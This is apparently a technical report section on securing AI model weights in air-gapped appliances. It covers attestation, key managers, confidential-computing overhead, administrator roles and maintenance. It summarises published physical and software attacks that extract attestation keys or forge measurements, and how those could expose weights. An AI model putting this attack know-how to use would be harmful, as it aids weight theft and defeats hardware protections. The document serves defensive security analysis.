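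1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes hashes of the software it loads. The GPU does the same for its firmware and settings, in a report with 64 records.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from both chips in reply.
3. **Signature.** Each chip signs its measurements together with the nonce. The GPU derives its signing key from a secret burned into it at manufacture, mixed with its firmware measurements, so altered firmware produces a different key.
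4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks that each signing key belongs to a genuine chip. For the GPU it follows five certificates, from the signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It also asks Nvidia whether any of them has been revoked.
5. **Policy check.** The verifier compares the measurements with approved values. Nvidia publishes the values for its drivers and firmware, and the model vendor sets the value for its own software. Any mismatch, or a security feature that someone has turned off, ends the process.
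6. **Release.** The key manager sends the data key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and starts accepting questions.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the virtual machine first creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its evidence. The signature then covers three things at once:

signature over (measurements, nonce, public key)

The nonce stops a customer from recording the evidence when the approved software starts, altering the software, and replaying the evidence. If the evidence didn't include the public key, the customer could run the approved virtual machine, copy its evidence, and attach their own key, which the key manager would then use to encrypt the data key. The chip signs the public key with the rest of the evidence, so only the virtual machine that passed the check can decrypt the reply.

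The procedure depends on the chips' signing keys staying secret, because anyone who extracts one can sign false measurements (see the next section). Attestation proves only which software is running, not whether it has bugs. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a crafted request read its memory, an attacker can steal the weights even though every check passes.

### Protecting the host's data or the vendor's weights

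Vendors usually sell confidential computing to protect a customer's data from a cloud company. For example, a hospital that rents a server wants to be sure the cloud's staff cannot read its patient records, so it checks the attestation from its own building before sending any data. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is a service of this kind.

In a sealed appliance, the customer has the hardware and the vendor is far away, so the technology has to work in the opposite direction, protecting the vendor's weights from the customer. Nvidia calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers. It has published a reference architecture for this case, in which the customer receives the model encrypted and the provider keeps exclusive control of the weights.

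The same chips serve both purposes, but the gaps in their protection matter much more when the host is the suspected attacker. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of that architecture, covers an administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory, copy readable weights from a drive or attach a debugging tool. It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use. Cohere's *Security Model* similarly lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks it does not eliminate.

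A hospital that rents from a cloud company can tolerate this omission, because the cloud's staff would have to find the right server among thousands. But the ministry's engineers know which rack to open. Nvidia's architecture gives a vendor good protection against the ministry's administrators working from their keyboards, but no guarantee against its hardware engineers.

### A design for both sides

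Pattern Labs and Anthropic aim to protect both the data and the model, and they list deployment on customers' premises as one use. They assume that the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that runs the hardware do not trust one another. The ministry both owns the data and runs the hardware, which simplifies the politics but gives the vendor's main opponent more control.

The design centers on a small program, the loader, that runs inside the protected area. It obtains the key by attestation, decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answers, and it should do nothing else. The loader contains no secrets, since anyone could take it apart and find them, so both sides can read its source code. The vendor looks for any way the weights could get out, and the ministry makes sure the loader does not save the ministry's questions for a technician to collect on the next visit.

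Reading the source code helps little if the program in the rack was built from different code. The paper's best remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. The vendor and the ministry each build the program and compare the results. The file's hash then goes into the vendor's policy, so the rack releases the key only to a program that both have examined.

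To protect a question, the analyst's computer checks the attestation and encrypts the text so that only the loader can read it. This hides the question from both the ministry's own server administrators and the vendor. Red Hat builds on this work in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* and argues that attestation has to be mutual when a proprietary model processes private data.

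Placing the key manager is harder. It can run in the cloud provider's key service, on a machine that the model's owner controls, or inside the protected area. An air-gapped rack cannot reach the cloud service, and it can reach the owner's machine only if the owner installs one in the customer's building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee to the owner is broken if someone else controls the key manager and only software rules protect it.

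In Nvidia's architecture, the model provider loads its keys into a key manager on the customer's premises. In one configuration that Nvidia has validated, the security company Fortanix, which sells versions for customers' own sites, supplies the verifier and key manager. Nvidia says the architecture does not protect against a compromised administrator of the verifier or key manager. An administrator who works for the ministry could add his own program to the approved list and receive the key without attacking any hardware. A vendor would therefore have to insist on a key manager whose rules only the vendor can change, probably in an HSM.

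Running the key manager inside the protected area avoids the need for an outside administrator. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this is in effect required by RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant for models that the most capable states might try to steal. But on some current systems, a protected program has nowhere safe to store anything permanently. The key manager can hold its keys in encrypted memory, but then it must run without interruption. A power cut would erase the keys, and a technician would have to come to restore the service.

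The paper lists several mistakes that can make a sound design insecure. A virtual machine in debug mode runs the approved program but lets the administrator watch it, so the key manager has to refuse to give it the key. The vendor also has to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws. Otherwise, the rack is open to the same kind of attack as BitLocker.

### Attestation without a network

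Attestation normally relies on the chip makers' servers for certificates, approved measurements and news of revoked certificates. An air-gapped site has to store copies of all three.

Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, documentation for a commercial product, describes the procedure. The isolated server produces a description of the certificates it needs. Someone carries that description to a connected computer, downloads the certificates from AMD, then carries them back and installs them. They include one certificate unique to the processor and two for the levels above it, up to AMD's root. Someone has to do this for every server, but it is not difficult.

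The revocation list takes more upkeep, because it expires. Anjuna's software refuses attestation if it has no current list, and by default it treats a list as out of date after 24 hours. An offline site can turn off that limit and rely on the expiry date that AMD sets. The customer's staff can load new lists with little risk to the vendor. AMD signs each list, so the staff cannot forge one, and the software rejects any list that has expired or is older than the one it already has. If the staff withhold new lists, the next attestation fails and the model does not start.

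Whoever controls the server's clock can get around revocation checks by making an expired list look current. Anjuna also provides an emergency override that suspends the checks altogether. An operator needs the override when a missing file has stopped a vital service, but a vendor would want to be the only one able to use it.

Even an up-to-date revocation list has limited value here, because AMD can revoke a certificate only if it knows that someone has stolen the key. If the ministry quietly extracts the key from its own processor, nobody will report the theft, and the certificate will never appear on the list.

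A local verifier alone is not enough to attest GPUs in an isolated rack. Nvidia's *Deployment Guide* recommends local attestation, in which the machine does its own checking, for air-gapped systems. But according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the verifier still uses Nvidia's online services for approved measurements and revocation checks. Intel describes the same dependence for its own attestation service. Nvidia's separate Trust Outpost product keeps copies of the measurements and revocation data on site. It requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

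The vendor also has to consider who runs the verifier. The hospital using the cloud runs its own, and cheating would endanger only its own records. At the ministry, the verifier protects the vendor from the ministry, so it cannot be an ordinary program on the ministry's computers. The vendor could put it inside an HSM, or in a confidential virtual machine that the vendor's technician checks at installation. This problem does not arise in the same form with Google's connected servers, because Google verifies them over the internet.

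### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a model by between almost nothing and more than a third, depending mostly on the software. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single Hopper GPU for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second the protected system produced.

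| Model | GPUs | Load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unmodified software | 1 B200 | Batch of 8 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 1 B200 | 64 requests at once | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | About 3% |
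| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 4 B200s | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | 14% |

Wang and colleagues report their results as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. These percentages are how much extra hardware a customer would need to make up for the lost speed.

Almost none of the cost comes from the model's arithmetic. On a single GPU, much of it comes from sending commands. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and generating the next token for a batch of eight with Qwen3.5-9B took about 185 of them:

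185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Without protection the whole step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay lengthens it by about half. A larger batch spreads the same delay over more tokens. Software can also record a long series of commands once and have the GPU replay it, which removes most of the delay.

The 39 percent loss has a different cause. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait while the software copies each finished token back to the main processor, whereas normally the GPU works on the next token during the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made a few other changes, which almost eliminated the loss on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of the slowdown on the H100, so it is unclear how much of that slowdown better software would remove. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity for similar systems. The larger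 of their two models also reached its limit earlier, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software cannot remove. The overhead matters most while the model processes the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once. A long answer spreads it over many tokens, so MiniMax-M2.7 lost only about 3 percent of its performance when it generated 2,048 tokens but 14 percent when it generated 256. Analysts who feed in long reports and ask for a paragraph would see losses near the higher figure. In a separate test on four GPUs, with 32,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, the loss was 14.5 percent.

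Using fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown from encryption because they exchange less data. On four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 had half the encryption slowdown it had on eight, and it ran at 94 percent of its eight-GPU speed. The problem is bigger for models that need more than one server, because confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different servers and the data has to take a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much slower this route is.

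A vendor can probably accept these losses. On a well-tuned server with eight GPUs, a 3 percent loss equals about a quarter of one GPU. But an air-gapped customer who receives new software once or twice a year may spend a long time on a version that loses a third of the server's capacity.

### What Google documents for Gemini

Google publishes much less about how it protects the air-gapped version of Gemini than about the connected one. It names the Intel and Nvidia technologies but doesn't say who runs the verifier, where the key manager is, or how revocation lists reach the site. In an isolated rack, the security of the weights depends heavily on all three.

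The connected version may not encrypt traffic between GPUs. The server that Google certifies has eight H200s, which are Hopper GPUs. If Google spreads one copy of Gemini over all eight in a single confidential virtual machine, it has to use Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. The alternative is to give each GPU its own virtual machine and its own copy of the model. Nothing would then cross NVLink, but the model would have to fit in one GPU's 141 gigabytes of memory, which at 8 bits a weight means fewer than 141 billion parameters.

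Google's documentation refers to confidential virtual machines in the plural, which is consistent with running separate copies of the model, though it might only mean that a customer can have several servers. Gemini 2.5 Flash could be small enough for this, but Google has not published its size. On the newer Blackwell servers, which can encrypt NVLink, Google could run a larger model across all eight GPUs without exposing the traffic between them.

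## Physical attacks on confidential computing

A server's processor encrypts what it writes to main memory, but the memory modules sit in sockets that anyone can reach after opening the case. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers disclosed five attacks that exploit this access. Four used a memory interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket to observe or alter the traffic, and each of those four setups cost less than $1,000. Encryption does not fully prevent such attacks because server processors encrypt memory in a way that trades some security for speed and capacity.

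### Encryption that repeats itself

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces the interposer attacks largely to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Here E is the encryption procedure. In this toy version, each address holds a single digit and the ciphertexts are invented:

| Step | Address | Data written | Ciphertext on the wires |
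|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | K4 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | R9 |
| 3 | 500 | 0 | K4 |
| 4 | 501 | 0 | T2 |

Someone watching the wires can see, without knowing the key, that the value at address 500 changed and then changed back. If they know it started as 0, they can recognize every later 0 at that address. Including the address in the formula makes the 0 at address 501 look different, but doesn't hide repeats at the same address.

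Real processors encrypt blocks of 16 bytes, which have far too many possible values to collect them all. But programs often choose from a short list of values. Suppose a program that signs messages uses four bits of its secret key at a time to pick one of 16 prepared numbers from a table. Someone who can match each choice to its table entry learns those four bits, so 64 choices reveal a 256-bit key.

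The encryption also lacks freshness, a guarantee that the processor is reading the latest data. An attacker who recorded K4 at step 1 could put it back after step 2, and the processor would decrypt it as a valid 0.

The first version of Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, guarded against both problems on personal computers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel dropped these protections in the server version as it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

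At that size, the protections slow down memory reads and take up a lot of memory. To detect old data, the processor needs a version number for every small piece of memory. An attacker could put back an old version number too, so another level of numbers has to protect the first, and so on until only one number is left, which is stored inside the processor. If a piece is 64 bytes and each number covers eight on the level below, 512 megabytes needs 8 levels above the first and 1 terabyte needs 12. In the worst case, one read involves a check at every level. If the numbers and their check codes take up 16 bytes for each piece, a terabyte of data would need another 256 gigabytes.

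### From BadRAM to TEE.fail

BadRAM, the earliest of the five attacks, needed no interposer. According to Heise's *BadRAM*, every memory module carries a small chip with a digital data sheet that the computer reads at startup. The researchers falsified the data sheet so that two addresses led to the same physical memory. They could then reach the protected memory of an AMD SEV-SNP machine through the second address. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on the attack. A check at startup can find such duplicate addresses.

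Battering RAM, which the same team disclosed in 2025, defeats the startup check with an interposer that costs less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves like ordinary wiring while the computer starts. The attacker later flips a switch that makes it redirect protected addresses, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The attack gave them plaintext access to SGX-protected memory and broke SEV-SNP's attestation on fully patched systems. The attacker needs only brief physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek.

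At about the same time, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented WireTap, an attack that reads data without altering it. They used it against SGX on Intel servers to extract the attestation key, which the machine uses to sign its evidence. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the second-hand electronics at under $1,000.

Both interposers worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues, including members of the WireTap team, showed with TEE.fail that the newer, faster DDR5 memory could be tapped too. They built a DDR5 interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyzer, an instrument that records electrical signals. Their setup could observe only one of the server's memory channels, so they modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. *New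 Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes.

TEE.fail recovered an Intel key that certifies the attestation keys for SGX and TDX from a fully updated machine that Intel's service rated as trusted. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, it recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Those processors have a newer feature that hides ciphertext from the administrator's software, but it does not hide the signals on the wires.

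The owner of a server can usually start it from another drive, and so can run the modified operating system even if an appliance vendor installed the original software. A customer setting up connected Gemini could in principle extract the processor's key before Google's technician arrives, although the researchers did not test Google's configuration.

### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters the contents of DDR5 memory instead of only observing its traffic. DDR5's redesigned command signals made Battering RAM's redirection impractical, so the DDRop board drops selected writes instead. The old data stays in memory, and the processor reads it as new. The parts cost $159, excluding labor and development. Unlike TEE.fail's equipment, the board works at the memory's normal speed, so the attack is harder to notice. According to The Hacker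 News (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

The attacker must visit the machine once, briefly, to install the board, and must also control the host's software. On TDX, the researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read that virtual machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working. They then copied the memory in readable form and restored the original settings, so the virtual machine showed no sign of the intrusion.

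They also started a virtual machine of their own and replaced the recorded measurement of its software with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks blocks the debug attack but not this one.

For a sealed appliance, the false measurement is the bigger problem. The ministry could start its own program on the vendor-approved rack, make it look like the vendor's loader, and request the key to the weights. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated the step this attack depends on, but did not try the attack with a real model.

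| Attack | Target | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | A memory module with a falsified data sheet | Access to protected memory through a second address | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief access to install an interposer; under 50 euros | Readable SGX memory; broken SEV-SNP attestation | Out of scope, according to Intel |
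| WireTap, 2025 | SGX, with DDR4 | Interposer and recording equipment; under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Out of scope, according to Intel |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | The same, plus a modified operating system; under $1,000 | Key behind SGX and TDX attestation; a signing key from an SEV-SNP virtual machine | Out of scope, according to both |
| DDRop, September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief access to install an interposer, plus control of the host; $159 in parts | Readable memory and false attestation on TDX | Both companies had advance notice |

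Equipment for physical attacks has become much cheaper. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that an eavesdropper could learn secrets from the memory addresses a program uses, which leave the processor unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an estimate that the equipment cost about $170,000. DDRop's parts cost roughly a thousandth of that, though the two devices serve different purposes.

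### Attacks with the case closed

A customer who administers an AMD host may not need to open the machine to attack it. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attack changes the routing inside the processor so that the security coprocessor, which sets up the memory protections at startup, writes to a device the attacker controls. The coprocessor's checks pass, but the protections are never in place. The host can then read and alter the virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation.

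*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) also used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As with faulTPM, an attacker needs to extract the secret only once.

Neither attack would trip a lid switch or damage a mesh, so even a vendor that builds a very good enclosure has to keep the customer from controlling the host's software. Google names Intel's technology for Gemini, so these two attacks do not apply to it directly.

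### What a stolen attestation key is worth

While an interposer exposes the server it is plugged into, a stolen attestation key can expose weights that have never been on that server, because its holder can sign false attestations on any computer. Even if that computer has no protection, the vendor's key manager would accept it as a genuine protected machine and send it the data key. The computer's owner could then decrypt and copy the weights.

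Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this route. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool without any protection while passing the checks for Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. To pass the Nvidia check, they presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine, without breaking into the GPU or extracting its key. A genuine GPU attestation therefore gives little assurance if the verifier cannot determine which machine the GPU is in.

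These attacks were not used to steal a closed model, but the film industry offers a close precedent. PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, relied on SGX to hide the disc decryption keys from the computer's owner. In *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, researchers extracted attestation keys from an outdated machine and used them to get the disc keys. The software's maker, CyberLink, had accepted outdated machines because making every customer install firmware updates was impractical. A model vendor whose air-gapped customers update once or twice a year will be tempted to do the same.

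Breaking one machine can also compromise many others if they share a secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node of the Secret Network blockchain and used it to obtain the master key that all the validators shared. Secret Network replied that neither data nor funds were at risk and that it had already introduced measures against the WireTap attack.

### From memory to weights

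None of the five attacks, as published, recovered the weights of a commercial AI model. The closest result is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Its relevance to an appliance depends on where the model runs. An attacker who watches main memory can track computation that uses it, but a large language model runs almost entirely on the GPUs.

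Watching ciphertext is also a poor way to copy a terabyte of weights. At 8 bits each, 16 weights fit into one encrypted block. To recognize a block, the attacker must already have seen the same 16 values at the same address under the same key. The software normally loads the weights once and doesn't change them, so the attacker has little to compare. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, describes the method as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values, which fits the choices a signing program makes much better than it fits weights.

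A thief would therefore do better to use these attacks to get the data key or to make the machine expose its memory in readable form. DDRop's debug attack does the latter. If someone used it while the weights were passing through main memory on the way to the GPUs, it should expose the weights and might also expose the data key. This is an inference from what the researchers did with other data.

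Reading the unencrypted weights in the GPU's memory looks much harder. An attacker would have to open the sealed package and tap thousands of microscopic connections without stopping the chip. None of the studies here attempted it. The case for the memory's safety rests on this apparent difficulty, and a well-equipped state laboratory might find the attack easier than a university would.

### Outside the threat model

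The manufacturers do not dispute these results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Google's connected Gemini relies on TDX, so its servers very probably use one of these processors.

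A reasonable argument for this position is that no chip can resist every physical attack, and a manufacturer that promised otherwise would have to chase each new one. Chuang and colleagues point out that the companies designed these features for data centers, where the operator provides the physical security. But many users adopt them to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They note that an attacker could reach a server through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, or access compelled by a government.

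The objection is even stronger for a sealed appliance, because the customer operates it. The manufacturers' position can hold when the threat is one dishonest employee, but when the threat is the customer's whole institution, that position excludes the attack the vendor has to worry about.

The vendor must then supply the missing physical protection. An enclosure that detects any opening could stop a customer from installing an interposer, and the alarm would only have to work once. But the enclosure has to cover the memory sockets as well as the key store, and the vendor has to close it before the customer first touches the machine. Google could do this with the racks it supplies for air-gapped sites. A customer who has already had a Dell server for weeks might have installed an interposer before anyone seals the machine.

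### Binding keys to known machines

The most practical defense for now is to give the weights only to particular machines. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificates tie the processor's attestation key to that identifier. Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds a certificate in which an organization vouches for the identifier, and the check takes about 5 milliseconds. Someone who breaks a second-hand server bought online could still forge attestation reports from it, but the key manager would reject them because that processor is not on the list of approved machines. The vendor should also record which GPUs belong with which processor, to make it harder for an attacker to use a report from a GPU elsewhere.

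This limits the possible attackers to people who can reach an approved machine, and Sakurai explicitly leaves them out of the threat model. The ministry has an approved machine in its own building. If it extracts that machine's key, or uses something like DDRop to falsify a measurement, the report will still carry an approved identifier. A connected key manager would at least record which customer's machine had made a suspicious request, but on an air-gapped site, nobody outside would see the request.

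Sakurai also suggests resetting the processor's attestation data when an organization puts a machine into service, which could make a key extracted earlier useless. That would help with a server the customer bought before the installation, but not if the customer repeats the attack afterward.

### Location checks

Ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is. An attacker could also silently divert an attested connection to a compromised machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this relaying.

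Several projects therefore try to prove that a machine is in a trustworthy place. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a statement that the machine belongs to them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an industry group, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may visit a site to confirm an entry. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a related proposal, uses a TPM to tie a confidential virtual machine to a known data center, so it is also exposed to the TPM's weaknesses.

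These checks suit a bank that wants to know whether its cloud server is in a guarded data center. For a sealed appliance, they can confirm that the rack is still at the ministry, where the suspected attacker works. This might stop the customer from reselling the rack or sending it to a laboratory, but a three-minute attack doesn't need a laboratory. If the customer bought the server, an ownership endorsement would also be signed by the party under suspicion.

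### Revocation and new hardware

When Intel fixes a flaw, it publishes new signed components, and verifiers can then refuse machines that have not installed them. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls this process Trusted Computing Base Recovery. It works well for software bugs, but TEE.fail succeeded on a fully updated machine, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. Sakurai notes that if somebody learns a machine's key has been stolen, an organization can revoke its own certificate faster than the manufacturer can act. For a sealed appliance, the vendor would need the power to revoke that certificate.

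A real fix requires new memory encryption in which the ciphertext changes with every write and the processor can recognize old data. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for such hardware, and Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (November 2026) reported that AMD was building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The protection appears to be for AMD's Versal line of programmable chips, not the processors that run SEV-SNP.

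The GPU-only key that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe would also help, because readable weights would never pass through the memory modules. But the GPU would have to check for itself which program was about to use the weights. If it relied on the main processor's report, a forged measurement would work as well as before.

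## Who administers the machine

Suppose the ministry's rack has an excellent enclosure, but ministry staff hold the administrator password. On an ordinary server, one of them could copy the decrypted weights over the internal network, and the technician who inspects the seal would find it intact.

Confidential computing makes this much harder, but someone still has to repair the hardware, install updates and decide which software may receive the key to the weights. That person can undo much of the protection without opening the enclosure.

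### Layers of control

Administration is several jobs, and different people can hold the rights to each:

| Layer | What someone who controls it can do |
|---|---|
| Physical keys | Open the rack, attach devices, remove parts, cut the power |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Switch the server on and off, use its keyboard and screen from elsewhere, start it from other software, replace its firmware |
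| Firmware | Run code before the operating system and choose which operating system starts |
| Operating system | Read any file and the memory of any ordinary program |
| Cluster software, which spreads programs over many servers | Decide which programs run where and which storage each can open |
| Model service | Create users, set limits, change filters, turn off logs |

Someone who controls one layer can usually take over those below it in the table. For example, an employee with only the BMC password can restart the server from an operating system he supplies and become its administrator. Measured boot limits the damage because the TPM releases its key only to approved software, but it does not help if the same employee can add software to the approved list.

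### Roles in Google's air-gapped system

Google (2025) describes three roles in a white paper on its air-gapped system. The infrastructure operator is the highest-level administrator. The operator's teams set up the hardware, install and patch software, watch security alerts and respond to incidents, according to Google's guide to the roles.

The platform administrator works for the customer. At the ministry, the administrator would decide which departments can use Gemini, how much computing power each gets and who can see which data. This is the highest role that Google grants to customers, and the only one that can give anyone access to customer data. Application operators are the customer's developers, who might build a tool that uses the model to summarize intelligence reports. They work within the platform administrator's rules.

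On paper, no one has both the ability to change the machine and authority over the ministry's data. For example, Google's *Predefined role descriptions*, written for the portable appliance, describes a security administrator who can rewrite permissions in the infrastructure but has no access to the customer's projects. However, software enforces these limits, and the infrastructure operator installs that software, so a rogue operator might be able to get around them.

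Someone trying to steal the weights would therefore want to be the infrastructure operator. The white paper offers two arrangements, with either Google or a partner as the operator, but its description of the role says the customer could also fill it. Sambi lists all three possible operators.

If Google's own staff operate the rack, the ministry has no legitimate way to log in to the lower layers. It still controls the electricity and physical access to the rack, so the staff need its permission to enter. A partner's staff are easier for a government to accept, but they may be subject to its orders.

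If the ministry's own cleared staff operate the rack, the separation of roles still protects against one dishonest employee, but not against the ministry itself, which employs all three groups. Google would then depend on confidential computing and on a key manager that the operator cannot reconfigure.

### AWS Outposts

AWS remains the operator of its Outposts racks, though it describes security as a responsibility shared with the customer. VMware's *Shared Responsibility Model Overview* explains the split more fully for a variant that runs VMware's software. In that variant, AWS provides and maintains the rack, servers, network equipment and power distribution, VMware looks after its own software, and the customer supplies an internet connection of at least 100 megabits a second.

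The customer also controls access to the room. AWS advises customers to admit electricians, cable installers, cooling engineers and the staff who escort AWS's technicians only when they have work to do. It recommends reviewing access regularly and automatically withdrawing permissions that have gone unused for a while.

AWS thus controls nearly everything except the physical keys. For a model vendor, this arrangement would stop the customer's administrators from copying files but would not stop the customer's engineers from attacking the hardware. It also depends on the network connection, which lets AWS do much of the work from its own offices. At an air-gapped site, whoever has the highest access rights has to be in the building.

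### A software update

Suppose the vendor has fixed a flaw and wants to update the ministry's air-gapped rack. Google documents how its software gets onto air-gapped systems. This example also includes joint approval and an escort, which are common precautions at sensitive sites but not part of Google's published rules.

1. The vendor signs the update with a private key that never leaves its own premises. The rack contains the matching public key and rejects software without a valid signature.
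2. An operator downloads the update on a connected computer and copies it to a portable drive. Google tells operators to check the files afterward against a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents.
3. The ministry's security staff scan the drive for malware on an isolated computer.
4. One person from the ministry and one from the vendor approve the installation.
5. A technician logs in with a hardware token while an escort watches. The rack checks the signature and refuses any version older than the one it already has. The technician updates one server, tests it and then continues with the others.
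6. The rack logs the change. The ministry keeps the drive, since it has touched a classified network, and the technician takes away a signed printout of the new version number.

The signature matters more than the checksum, because anyone who can replace the file on its way to the site may be able to replace the checksum too, unless it travels separately. Google also lets operators choose between SHA-256 and the older MD5, which researchers broke long ago. A dishonest insider who prepares the files can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same MD5 checksum. For the portable appliance, Google's *Update and patch device* instructs operators to move the files to a laptop used for the upgrade. A signature that the rack checks would also protect against tampering on that laptop.

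The vendor has to trust the ministry to let the technician in, even if the update fixes a vulnerability that the ministry hopes to exploit.

The ministry has to trust the vendor about the contents. Scanning finds known malware in ordinary program files, but the weights arrive encrypted, so staff cannot examine them. They can insist that the loader treat the file only as numbers and never run any part of it as a program. They can also test the new model with a standard set of questions before analysts rely on it, though this will not reveal behavior that only an unusual question triggers.

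### A failed drive

The next month a drive fails at night. The system keeps several copies of its data, so the analysts notice nothing, but the operator gets an alert and opens a repair ticket. The vendor first wants evidence that the drive has failed, because a fake fault is a good pretext for opening the rack.

The replacement drive comes from spares kept in the building, since a delivery could take weeks to clear security. A drive contains a small computer with its own firmware, so the technician checks the serial number and firmware version against the vendor's list. The vendor must either trust the ministry not to have altered the spares or keep them in a sealed box that only the vendor's technician opens.

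Two people unlock the rack, one with the ministry's key and one with the vendor's. Many servers hold their drives in bays at the front, so the technician can change one without opening the case. To replace a failed memory module, the technician has to open the case and reach the sockets where an attacker would install an interposer. The vendor also has to put the tamper sensors into a maintenance mode. Because the escort works for the ministry, the vendor should send a second person to count the parts that go in and come out.

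Both sides have a claim on the old drive, which may contain the ministry's documents as well as the weights. The simplest solution is usually to destroy it with both sides present.

When the new drive does not start, the technician needs more access rights than usual to find out why. Google says that changing the stored operating system images or firmware on its system requires "diagnostic access", a privileged mode that operators get through a support ticket. This emergency access is dangerous for the vendor because it bypasses the normal limits. It also worries the customer, who may have to wait for the vendor's permission during an outage.

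A vendor could grant emergency access to an isolated rack without a permanent master password:

1. The rack displays a random number.
2. The technician reports it to the vendor from a telephone outside the secure room.
3. The vendor signs a permit for that rack:

permit = signature over (rack number, random number, rights granted, duration)

The rack accepts the permit once and counts the minutes itself, so nobody can extend the permit by changing the clock. A typical signature is 64 bytes, or 128 hexadecimal characters, which is tedious to type but fits easily in a printed code that a scanner can read. The ministry could also require its own signature, so that the vendor could not open the system without the ministry knowing.

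Both sides need a log that neither can rewrite. Google promises audit trails that nobody can alter. Each new entry in such a log can include a hash of the previous one, much as the TPM chains its boot measurements. If the vendor's technician takes away a copy of the latest hash, nobody can later change the earlier entries without the vendor noticing at the next visit. But someone who controls the logging program can still leave out events that happen between visits.

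### Flaws in the management controller

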